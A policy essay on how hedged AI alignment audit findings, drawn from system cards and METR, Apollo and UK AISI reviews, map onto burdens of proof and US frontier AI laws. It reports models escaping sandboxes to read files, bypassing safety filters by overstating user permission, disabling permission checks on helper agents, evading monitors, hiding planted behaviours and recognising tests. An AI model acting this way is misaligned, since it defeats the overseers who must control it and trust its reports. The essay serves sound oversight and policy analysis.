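# Turning Hedged AI Alignment Findings into Legal Pass-or-Fail Decisions

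## What an alignment audit reports and what a legal verdict requires

An alignment audit examines whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model behaves as its developer intends. Among other things, auditors look for deception, sabotage of the work people give the model, and resistance to human control. They usually report their findings cautiously, saying, for example, that they saw no sabotage in the situations they tried but cannot exclude it elsewhere. California and the European Union now put legal duties on the developers of the most capable models, and the officials and judges who apply those duties must give yes-or-no answers about whether the developer complied and whether the model may go on sale. Turning a cautious finding into a yes-or-no answer is a legal problem as much as a scientific one, and people who agree on every test result can still disagree about how to do it.

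### What auditors examine, and who they are

*Spilling the Beans* (2025), a paper on teaching models to report their own hidden aims, traces the recent term "alignment audit" to Marks and colleagues. In 2025 they deliberately trained a model to have a bad aim, using a flawed scoring system that the model could exploit, and then compared auditing techniques by how well each helped diagnose the fault. They wanted to know whether a model that seems well behaved is secretly pursuing something else. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) sorts auditing techniques by what the auditor can access. Some auditors search the training data for material that could have taught the model a bad habit. "Black-box" auditors only converse with the model and try prompts that might draw out what it conceals. "White-box" auditors study the numerical activity inside the model.

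Developers do most of this work themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. Its staff looked for lying, reward hacking (earning credit for a task by a trick instead of doing it), attempts to escape a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) and signs that the model had detected that it was being tested. Experts read hundreds of transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did. They also generated tens of thousands more in targeted tests, and used automated tools to screen the model's training and its use within the company.

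Anthropic concedes that external evaluators caught some recent incidents that its own evaluations missed. In one, a testing partner was running Fable 5.1 in a sandbox when the model, in a single trial out of thousands, exploited a weakness and read files it should not have reached. The partner then searched its earlier results and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity because the model did not hide its actions and altered nothing outside the test.

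The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined pre-release versions of two Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, as part of an ongoing collaboration with Anthropic. Its earlier *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the method. The researchers had four models play a research assistant inside an AI company and asked them to help with safety research, including research meant to change the model's own behaviour. Every task offered chances to do the job badly on purpose, but the researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models.

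Most of what the public learns about such work comes from a system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by a research centre that compared several system cards, describes them as technical reports on how developers build, evaluate and deploy their systems. The cards often include results from outside testers too. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has a section on UK AISI's testing alongside sections on honesty and sandbox escapes.

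The developer, though, writes the card and decides what goes in it. Before publishing the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic had another of its models compare the draft with the company's internal discussions. The review found the draft accurate and candid but expressed reservations about what it included, because two more observations of worrying behaviour appeared only in aggregate. Anthropic answered that it needed third parties' approval to describe them and thought them less concerning than the sandbox incident. That may well be right, but a regulator with only the card cannot check it.

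### Why a finding can stay open and a verdict cannot

A scientist who lacks the evidence to settle a question can say so and plan another experiment. Alignment auditors have good reasons to leave questions open. Souly and colleagues warn that they might miss a model that tends toward sabotage, because it might act only when it is highly confident it won't be caught, or wait for some trigger. They also tested a limited set of scenarios and looked only at sabotage of safety research.

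Another problem is that models can often tell a test from real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) cites the Mythos 5.2 card, which reports that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, the model's internal states linked a belief that it was being tested to some concrete choice it made. The share for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how that belief changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, a reader knows to discount a clean result (a test for a bad behaviour that did not find it) but cannot tell by how much.

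Some uncertainty remains however much an auditor tests. Anthropic describes some behaviours as so rare that no feasible number of investigations could characterise them well, and regards this as an inherent limit of behavioural testing. An honest auditor reports this residual uncertainty. Anthropic, for example, labelled one of its own results, on a model's ability to run influence campaigns, "inconclusive".

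Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that judges have a legal obligation to deliver a judgment and cannot answer *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear". Regulators have somewhat more room because they can ask for another test or attach conditions. But the model is either in use or not in use while they wait, so postponing the decision in effect temporarily allows or blocks its use.

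Developers also turn findings into verdicts whenever they release a model, and they do not always state the rule they use. Anthropic's published safety framework sets out how the company assesses severe risks and what it does at each risk level. Mowshowitz writes that the company applies the framework's thresholds by gathering a lot of data and then deciding by feel, though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. A company can decide this way, but a public authority that blocks a product or imposes a fine generally has to give reasons that the losing side can contest.

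### Burdens and standards of proof

Courts faced this difficulty long before AI, and they handle it by assigning the burden of proof in advance. Linna and Linna describe this burden as a mechanism for managing uncertainty about facts, which determines which party bears the consequences when a fact is not proved. The details vary by country and field of law, and some legal systems split the burden in two.

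The **burden of production** is the duty to present evidence on a question. A party that has this duty and presents nothing can lose the point without the court weighing any evidence. The **burden of persuasion** determines which side loses if all the evidence leaves the question unsettled. The two burdens can fall on different parties. In American job-discrimination suits, for example, the employer may have to present a lawful reason for a dismissal, while the worker still has to convince the court that the dismissal was discriminatory.

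The **standard of proof** is how sure the decision-maker must be. In common-law countries, it is "more likely than not" in ordinary civil cases and "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal cases. Some civil matters use a standard in between.

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on these rules. A developer called Harrow wants to sell a model to medical laboratories, and the law forbids the sale of any model with a tendency to sabotage its users' work. Auditors ran 500 simulated laboratory jobs and saw no sabotage. However, the model seemed to recognise a third of the jobs as tests, and the auditors tried only one kind of laboratory work. Nobody disputes these findings. The judge concludes that the model is probably free of the tendency. If asked for a number, she would say 70%.

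Suppose the law sets a high standard of proof, say 90%, though courts seldom state their standards as numbers. The same evidence then leads to opposite outcomes depending on who has to prove their case. If Harrow must prove that the model is safe, Harrow loses because the judge sees only a 70% chance of safety, and the model stays off the market. If the government must prove that the model is dangerous, the government loses because the judge sees only a 30% chance of danger, and the model goes on sale.

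Under the "more likely than not" standard, Harrow wins whichever side bears the burden of persuasion, since 70 is more than half. The burden then matters only if the judge finds the two sides evenly balanced or the evidence too thin to form any view. A higher standard widens the range of doubtful cases in which the side with the burden loses.

The burden of production would also matter, because Harrow holds the transcripts and controls access to the model. A government that had to prove danger without seeing either would nearly always lose, even if the model were dangerous. A legislature could leave the burden of persuasion with the government and still require Harrow to hand over its audit records. Which side should carry each burden is contested, and the usual principles conflict. According to Linna and Linna, each party generally has to prove its own claims, with exceptions for weaker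 parties such as consumers, and courts can consider how hard it is to prove a negative. It would be hard to prove that a model has no tendency to sabotage, which is a negative claim.

### Three legal moments

The law can put its question to Harrow at three different times, and the question changes with the time.

When a model needs permission before release, an authority decides whether it may go on the market. Nobody has come to harm yet, so the authority has to predict whether anyone will, and the audit may be most of the evidence it has. The applicant usually has to make the case for approval, and a refusal prevents it from selling the model even if it has done nothing wrong.

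To penalize a developer for breaking a duty, an enforcement agency usually has to prove that the developer failed to do something the law requires. The failure need not have caused harm. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The decision may not depend at all on whether the model is safe. If Harrow promised 500 test jobs and ran 300, it broke its promise even if the model is harmless. Running all 500 with care would have kept the promise, even if the model later turned out to be dangerous.

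**Compensation after harm.** Suppose the model does ruin a laboratory's experiments, and the laboratory sues. The laboratory must usually prove that it suffered a loss and that something Harrow is legally responsible for caused it. The incident may have settled whether the model could behave this way, so the earlier audit matters mainly as evidence of what Harrow knew and how carefully it looked.

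A clean audit result may therefore be weak support for granting permission but a strong defence against a penalty. Arguments about whether an audit is "good enough" often go wrong because one side is thinking about the decision to grant permission and the other about the decision to impose a penalty.

### False pass and false fail

Any rule will sometimes produce the wrong verdict, either a **false pass**, which clears a dangerous model, or a **false fail**, which blocks or penalises a safe one.

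There is some evidence on how a false pass could occur. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty. The models rarely confessed when questioned, and most or all of this resistance came from training. An automated investigator, itself an AI model, examined each one and named up to ten suspicions. It identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. These figures do not give the miss rate of a real audit. The investigator was a fairly small model working alone on a limited budget, whereas a developer combines many methods and people. However, the investigator knew there was something to find, which a real auditor does not.

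False fails can come from automated graders. Souly and colleagues used an AI grader to flag possible sabotage, and when people reviewed a sample of the flagged transcripts, every one was a false alarm. The institute's staff based their conclusion on human review, so the false alarms did not affect it. A law that treated each automated flag as a breach would have punished developers for sabotage that never happened.

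With a given body of evidence, a stricter release rule produces fewer false passes and more false fails, and a laxer rule does the reverse. Better tests can reduce both. False passes are easier to discover, because a dangerous model in wide use may eventually cause an incident that people can trace. When a safe model is kept off the market, users go without it, but there is almost no other evidence of the mistake. A regulator therefore can't tell from experience alone whether its rule is too strict.

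People disagree about how to turn hedged findings into verdicts largely because they disagree about which of these errors to risk and who should bear the consequences. Some think developers should have to prove their models safe, with any remaining doubt counting against them. Others would let developers release a model unless the government proves it dangerous. A third group wants courts to judge the developer's conduct and public statements, which ordinary evidence can establish, instead of the model's hidden tendencies. A fourth would replace the single pass line with graded findings and conditional approval. A fifth accepts that doubt will remain after any audit and would address it through liability for harm, backed by insurance.

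## How system cards and government test reports word their findings

Developers write system cards partly with regulators in mind. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 against its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and against a Frontier Compliance Framework that it wrote to meet California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A cautious sentence about alignment can therefore reach an official as part of the developer's case that it complied.

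Six kinds of hedge recur in recent system cards and reviews, and each leaves a different question open. Suppose Harrow, the hypothetical developer that wants to sell a model to medical laboratories, had used the same hedges in its own card, and a government lawyer was arguing against the sale.

### Nothing found

Anthropic writes that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 "did not find any instances of sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming on a test or task), and that it also found no overtly malicious actions or long-running deception. This result does not establish whether the monitoring would have caught sandbagging if there had been any.

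Harrow's lawyer could reasonably answer that the same monitoring caught the model working around safety filters, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and launching helper agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, so the system can pick up rare events. The government's lawyer would reply that the model was cutting corners to finish a user's task, and that a model with a goal of its own to hide would be harder to catch. In the tests behind OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model sometimes evaded the company's monitors when told to try. The news site Transformer reports that OpenAI concedes it "would likely be unable to catch" covert sandbagging. The concession concerns another company's model, but it suggests asking any developer what its monitoring would have shown if the model had been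 sandbagging.

A test result with no failures can also look stronger in one document than in another. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. The company built the test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, exposed weaknesses in its controls. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its target in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0%. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a caveat to it: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

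Both statements can be true, since the 0% describes one test modelled on one incident. How much a score of zero proves also depends on the number of trials. But the government's lawyer would ask which statement the developer endorsed on the day of release. OpenAI's change log for the card lists six entries dated between September 9 and September 29, 2026, so a court would first have to decide which version it was reading. Harrow's lawyer would present such a correction as a sign of good faith, and it may well be.

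### Low but not zero

Anthropic also grades risk in words. In its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it called the overall risk "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk for Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In the September card for Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low". The rating stayed at "low" for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with that rating.

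None of these phrases includes a number, so a reader learns how Anthropic ranks its own models but not how likely a catastrophe is. One judge might take "very low" to mean one in a thousand, and another one in a million. Harrow's lawyer would say that no product is free of risk, so a law requiring zero risk would ban everything. The government's lawyer would treat "not negligible" as an admission that Harrow foresaw the harm and went ahead.

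A lawyer could cite the change from "very low" to "low" as proof of growing danger or as proof of caution. Anthropic attributes it to increased uncertainty after recent disclosures of how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as adding that its arguments "likely still support" the "very low" rating, so the official rating is worse than the one Anthropic thinks it could probably justify. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that he was sceptical of these reports at first but came to value them because Anthropic used them to reveal a lot that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. Punishing the downgrade could discourage such disclosures, because a company that expects its admissions to be quoted against it in court will probably make fewer of them.

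Behind the single word is a longer argument. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, the company builds its judgment about misalignment from eight numbered claims. The third is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", in other words that the models probably do not have seriously bad aims that show up across most situations and that Anthropic has missed. Four supporting claims carry weaker words:

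- experience with earlier models makes such misalignment "unlikely";
- experience with training processes that staff deliberately designed to go wrong makes it "somewhat unlikely";
- the training these particular models went through makes it "somewhat unlikely";
- the alignment assessment makes it "unlikely".

Four reasons for doubting something can together support a stronger conclusion than any one of them alone, provided they are independent. If they share a flaw, they support it much less. Anthropic lists a possible shared flaw among its limitations, namely that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the company's experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones would both be weaker evidence.

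A government lawyer would probably single out the sixth claim. If unknown pervasive misalignment exists, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from it only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The overall rating of "low" therefore depends heavily on that misalignment being absent, which is the hardest thing to establish by testing.

### Partial coverage

Some hedges concern how little the evaluator saw. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed parts of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call the review "relatively lightweight" and say they worked solely from the company's internal version of the report. They could therefore judge whether the evidence Anthropic chose to present supported its argument, but could not check that evidence against the company's records.

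Findings also depend on which version of the model was tested. Anthropic takes snapshots during training and gives outside evaluators different ones, some with safety training and some without. The results in the Mythos 5.1 card come from the final snapshots unless otherwise noted, but the card still has to specify whether each test concerns Mythos 5.1 or Fable 5.1, the version with extra safeguards. If Harrow's auditors had examined an early snapshot, Harrow's lawyer would argue that later training only improved the model, and the government's lawyer would point out that nobody had audited the product on sale.

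Government testers limit their findings in the same way. UK AISI's sabotage case study covered only safety research, so Harrow could not honestly cite a result like that for medical laboratory work.

A test's coverage can limit what a bad finding shows, just as it can for a clean one. The trade publication Forkast reports that UK AISI found GPT-6 Astra able to carry out supply-chain attacks, which reach their victims through software those victims already trust. In simulated environments, the model wrote malicious code, created fake identities and pushed malware into code repositories. This shows that the model can carry out such attacks, but not whether it would do so unprompted in ordinary use. The lawyers would reverse their positions here, with Harrow's stressing the limits of the test and the government's arguing that the simulation was realistic enough.

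Anthropic states outright, as the seventh of its eight claims, that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that its list of ways a model could cause catastrophe is complete enough to rely on. A developer needs a claim like this because auditing every listed danger proves little if the list is too short, but tests for those dangers cannot confirm that the list is complete enough.

### Tests the model seemed to recognise

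Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before release and saw little misbehaviour. It also saw the model recognise tests more often than before, in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. Apollo concluded, as quoted by Transformer, that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

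The last two words matter to a lawyer because they mean Apollo is not offering the result as evidence that the model is dangerous or that it is safe. Whichever side bears the burden of persuasion has to find other evidence.

Developers count test recognition in different ways, which affects how damaging a figure sounds. Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%. According to cheema, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. The figure includes only scores of 6 or more, which are given for a belief tied to "a concrete choice or action". Scores of 2 to 5 cover weak evidence, or cases where the belief is present but isn't connected to anything the model does. The model may therefore have suspected a test in more than 43% of the transcripts. By the same measure, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 36% and Opus 5 scored 32%.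 These figures can't be compared with Apollo's 41.1%, which comes from a different model and different tests.

Harrow's lawyer could offer to throw out the affected transcripts and rely on the rest. That would be better than ignoring the problem, but the discarded transcripts may not be a random sample. Scenarios that give a model an obvious chance to misbehave are also the most likely to look staged, so the remaining transcripts might consist largely of dull tasks in which no model would misbehave. The lawyer could also argue that the "concrete choice" was often harmless, such as remarking that the situation looked artificial. That may be true, but cheema complains that Anthropic gives readers little or nothing to check it with.

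### Thresholds treated as met

Safety frameworks usually impose extra duties when a model reaches a certain level of capability, but a developer may adopt those duties before it knows that the model has reached that level. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI determined that the model "might reach" the level it calls Critical for cyber capability, and on that basis tightened security, encrypted the model's files and paused work that did not yet comply. By the time of release, it had concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Anthropic made a more general promise to write sabotage risk reports, to the standard of one of its higher thresholds, for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. It said it did this "so as not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities".

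In both cases the developer describes its own conduct without saying whether the model has the capability. This is sensible engineering, since proof could come only after the harm, but it is awkward for everyone in a dispute. The government's lawyer would argue that a developer that treats a threshold as met takes on every duty its framework attaches to that threshold. Harrow's lawyer would answer that taking a precaution does not amount to admitting the threshold was met, and that a company should be free to adopt some safeguards voluntarily without owing all of them. The first dispute over California's law involves a precautionary label of this sort on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

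Anthropic has also done the opposite, declining to treat a threshold as met when a score suggested it was. It tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns, and the score fell within the range that the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top to be distinguished, and because the people being manipulated were simulated. Both criticisms are fair, but the company could presumably have made them before it saw the score. A government lawyer would ask whether Harrow would have questioned the test as closely if the model had passed.

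Anthropic's treatment of biological and chemical weapons falls between these two positions. The company judges, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the threshold for replacing rare experts, and it keeps the biological safeguards it used for the previous Fable model. Readers can't tell from this how close the company thought the decision was.

### An evaluator that gives no opinion

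Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, going a step further than it later did with GPT-6 Astra. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo tested early versions of the model and saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary work. But the model so often voiced awareness of being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments.

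An evaluator that declines to give an opinion makes no claim about the model, but lawyers on either side could still cite its work. Harrow's lawyer would quote the preliminary result and say that an independent expert had looked and found nothing egregious. The government's lawyer would say that the same expert had looked and refused to vouch for the model. Both would be overreaching, because Apollo's reason for declining concerned what its tests could show and supports neither a pass nor a fail.

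Alongside their graded levels of assurance, financial auditors have a formal category for cases where they cannot reach a conclusion, the disclaimer of opinion, which readers of company accounts treat as a warning. AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent. A developer can list an evaluator among its external testers, describe the outcome in a paragraph, and leave readers to notice that the evaluator made no assessment. A regulator that accepts "external testing" as evidence of compliance should at least ask whether the tester reached a conclusion.

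### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Developers or evaluators wrote most of the hedges above themselves. In its work on Anthropic, METR saw the private evidence as an outside reader and disputed the public wording.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In its review, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but rejected the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR would "likely disagree" with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed only because better evidence had since appeared, including its own tests of the model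 and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

An authority deciding on release would mainly ask whether the model was safe, while one considering a penalty might ask whether the developer had adequate grounds for saying so. On METR's account, the answer would be yes to the first question and no to the second.

METR reviewed the August report in November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thinks it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

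In the public version of its report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

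The public sentence is accurate if the true figure is 1.97, and Harrow's lawyer would defend it on that ground. But most readers would take it to mean a figure comfortably below two. Courts often face statements that are literally true but misleading. Here, though, someone has to see the private version before anyone can ask whether the public one misleads.

METR also published its own estimate of the speed-up, for October, but this time the public could see much less of the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between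 March 2024 and October 2025, though Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. It gives a factor of about 1.9 in METR's main analysis and 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well.

Full disclosure would have let other experts offer their own interpretations, though it would not have ended the argument. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to put it together. With the redactions, METR says, readers depend on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but maintained that the details were commercially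 sensitive.

The terms of the engagements explain some of this. For the October review of the misalignment section, METR saw only Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted anything, but did neither. For the November assessment, METR also received unreleased models' benchmark scores, internal training data and interviews with staff. This made its opinion better informed, but Anthropic redacted much of this material, which made the opinion harder for the public to check. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

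Confidentiality is a smaller obstacle for a regulator than for the public, because an agency with the legal power can read the unredacted report in private. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for that purpose. A regulator without such a power would have METR's conclusion but little means of testing it. If Harrow contested the conclusion, its lawyer would rightly object to evidence that nobody present could examine.

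### A threshold met on expected progress

Even people close to the evidence read the threshold differently. After reading the November assessment and Anthropic's framework, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. A few days later, Anthropic released its system card for Mythos 5.2, in which it did not treat the model as triggering the threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz disputes that decision.

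On November 10, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on anything it had observed in current models. The framework allows this because the threshold applies whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. The card and the filing are probably consistent, if the card concerned what Mythos 5.2 can do and the filing concerned what its successors will do, but a government lawyer could easily argue that they conflict.

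A developer that says a threshold is met on the basis of a forecast has a view about what its present model can do, unlike one that treats the threshold as met for safety's sake because it doesn't know. The forecast is about models that do not exist yet, so no test of Mythos 5.2 could show it to be wrong. Harrow's lawyer would stress that the forecast is not an admission about the product on sale. The government's lawyer would ask when the expectation began, because the duties start then under a rule that covers expected progress. Anthropic had already written in its private August report, before it released either Mythos 5.1 or Mythos 5.2, that exceeding a factor of two seemed plausible. Harrow's lawyer would have to argue that finding something plausible falls short of expecting it.

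## What current laws ask a developer to satisfy

Whether a hedge such as "low rather than very low" helps or hurts a developer depends on the legal question. Few current AI laws make compliance depend on whether a model is safe. In the American states that have legislated, a court would decide whether the developer published certain documents, followed its own safety framework and avoided misleading statements. European Union law goes further by requiring the developer to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A Chinese standard sets numerical pass marks for the content of a model's answers, but not for the model's honesty or controllability.

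Three states have passed laws on frontier models. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its current text comes from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which repealed and replaced the earlier version. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but its main duties do not apply until 2028.

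The three acts share much of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and apply most duties only to "large" developers (more than $500 million in annual revenue). This section assumes that Harrow, the hypothetical seller of a laboratory model, is a large developer.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

All three acts concern "catastrophic risk" and define it in the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

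- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Alignment audits are mainly relevant to evasion of control. If Harrow's model secretly sabotaged its users' experiments, a lawyer could argue that it had evaded their control. But the risk would fall outside all three acts unless a single incident could hurt more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

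The word "foreseeable" gives clean results some legal weight. If Harrow searched carefully and found nothing, it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the risk. Describing the risk as "very low but not negligible" would weaken that argument. The government would still have to show that the risk was material, and no legislature set a numerical threshold for "material."

### Did the developer publish the required documents?

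A large developer must publish a safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework", covering ten topics. These include how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, so a vague paragraph might satisfy California's law but not New York's.

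The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable.

Harrow would comply with these requirements whether it reported finding dangerous behaviour, finding none, or getting an inconclusive test result. It could also comply by truthfully listing an evaluator that had tested the model and declined to give an opinion, since the law requires it to disclose only the extent of the evaluator's involvement. According to an analysis prepared for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans", and neither does the enacted version.

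Developers may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The retention requirement is useful in a dispute like the one over Anthropic's private and public estimates of its research speed-up, because the unredacted text will still exist if a court orders the company to produce it.

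Some reports go only to officials. Large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They can do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. In New York, the default is also every three months, but a new office in the Department of Financial Services has to agree to any other schedule.

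Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or within 24 hours in all three states if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm, but one is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

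Therefore, if an auditor catches a model deceiving its developer in a test built for that purpose, no one has to file a report. That is probably sensible, since otherwise the developers that test most rigorously would look the most dangerous. It also means most alignment findings reach officials through published summaries rather than incident reports. Even the Fable 5.1 sandbox incident, in which the model read files it should not have reached, would probably not count as a reportable incident, because the model did not hide what it did.

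New York and Illinois have one rule that resembles a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file, and the fine for lacking one is $1,000 a day. But the statement mostly covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contact people, and the rule gives officials no power to refuse a model because they doubt its safety. New York could ask for more later, since the new office can make rules and the act allows it to consider further reporting and publication requirements (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

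### Did the developer follow its own safety framework?

In all three states, a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, but it sets the capability thresholds and chooses the safeguards that go with them. It can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

These rules give a developer a reason to promise less, or to word its promises more loosely. An attorney general could easily check whether Harrow ran the 500 test jobs it had promised. If Harrow had promised "appropriate testing", the two sides would first have to argue about what that meant.

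A clean audit result often has little bearing on whether a developer kept its promises, but a framework can make safety part of the promise. If Harrow promised to release only models that it had shown were unlikely to commit sabotage, a court would have to decide whether the audit showed that, and every gap in the audit's coverage would matter.

In each state, only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits for violations, but California's act does not. California's penalties depend on severity, with a maximum of $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's original RAISE Act set its limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More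 Closely with California*. For the smallest company that qualifies as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller companies that train frontier models have some of the same duties but do not face these penalties.

None of the acts assigns the burden of persuasion in a penalty case. The ordinary rule for civil suits would presumably apply, so the attorney general would have to prove that the developer more likely than not committed the violation. If so, remaining uncertainty about what the developer did would favour the developer.

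Another part of SB 53 does shift the burden of proof to the developer. Suppose a safety employee sues Harrow for punishing her after she reported a danger. Once she shows that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor, Harrow must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Because the California Legislature imposed this demanding burden for whistleblower retaliation but not for model safety, a court would probably treat the difference as deliberate.

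Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer "has substantially complied" and describe any material deviations.

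This is a compliance audit, not an alignment audit. The auditor must have access to technical expertise in frontier safety but need not test the model. If Harrow ran every test it had promised and described the results accurately, the auditor could report substantial compliance even if the tests did not resolve the sabotage question.

The auditor also applies a looser test than the attorney general. A company can comply substantially and still break one specific promise, and the Illinois General Assembly did not make a favourable audit a defence. Still, an attorney general would find it awkward to seek a penalty over something the auditor had examined and accepted. The audit also covers the ban on misleading statements, because that ban is in the same section of the act. Auditors may have to judge whether a phrase like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" is misleading.

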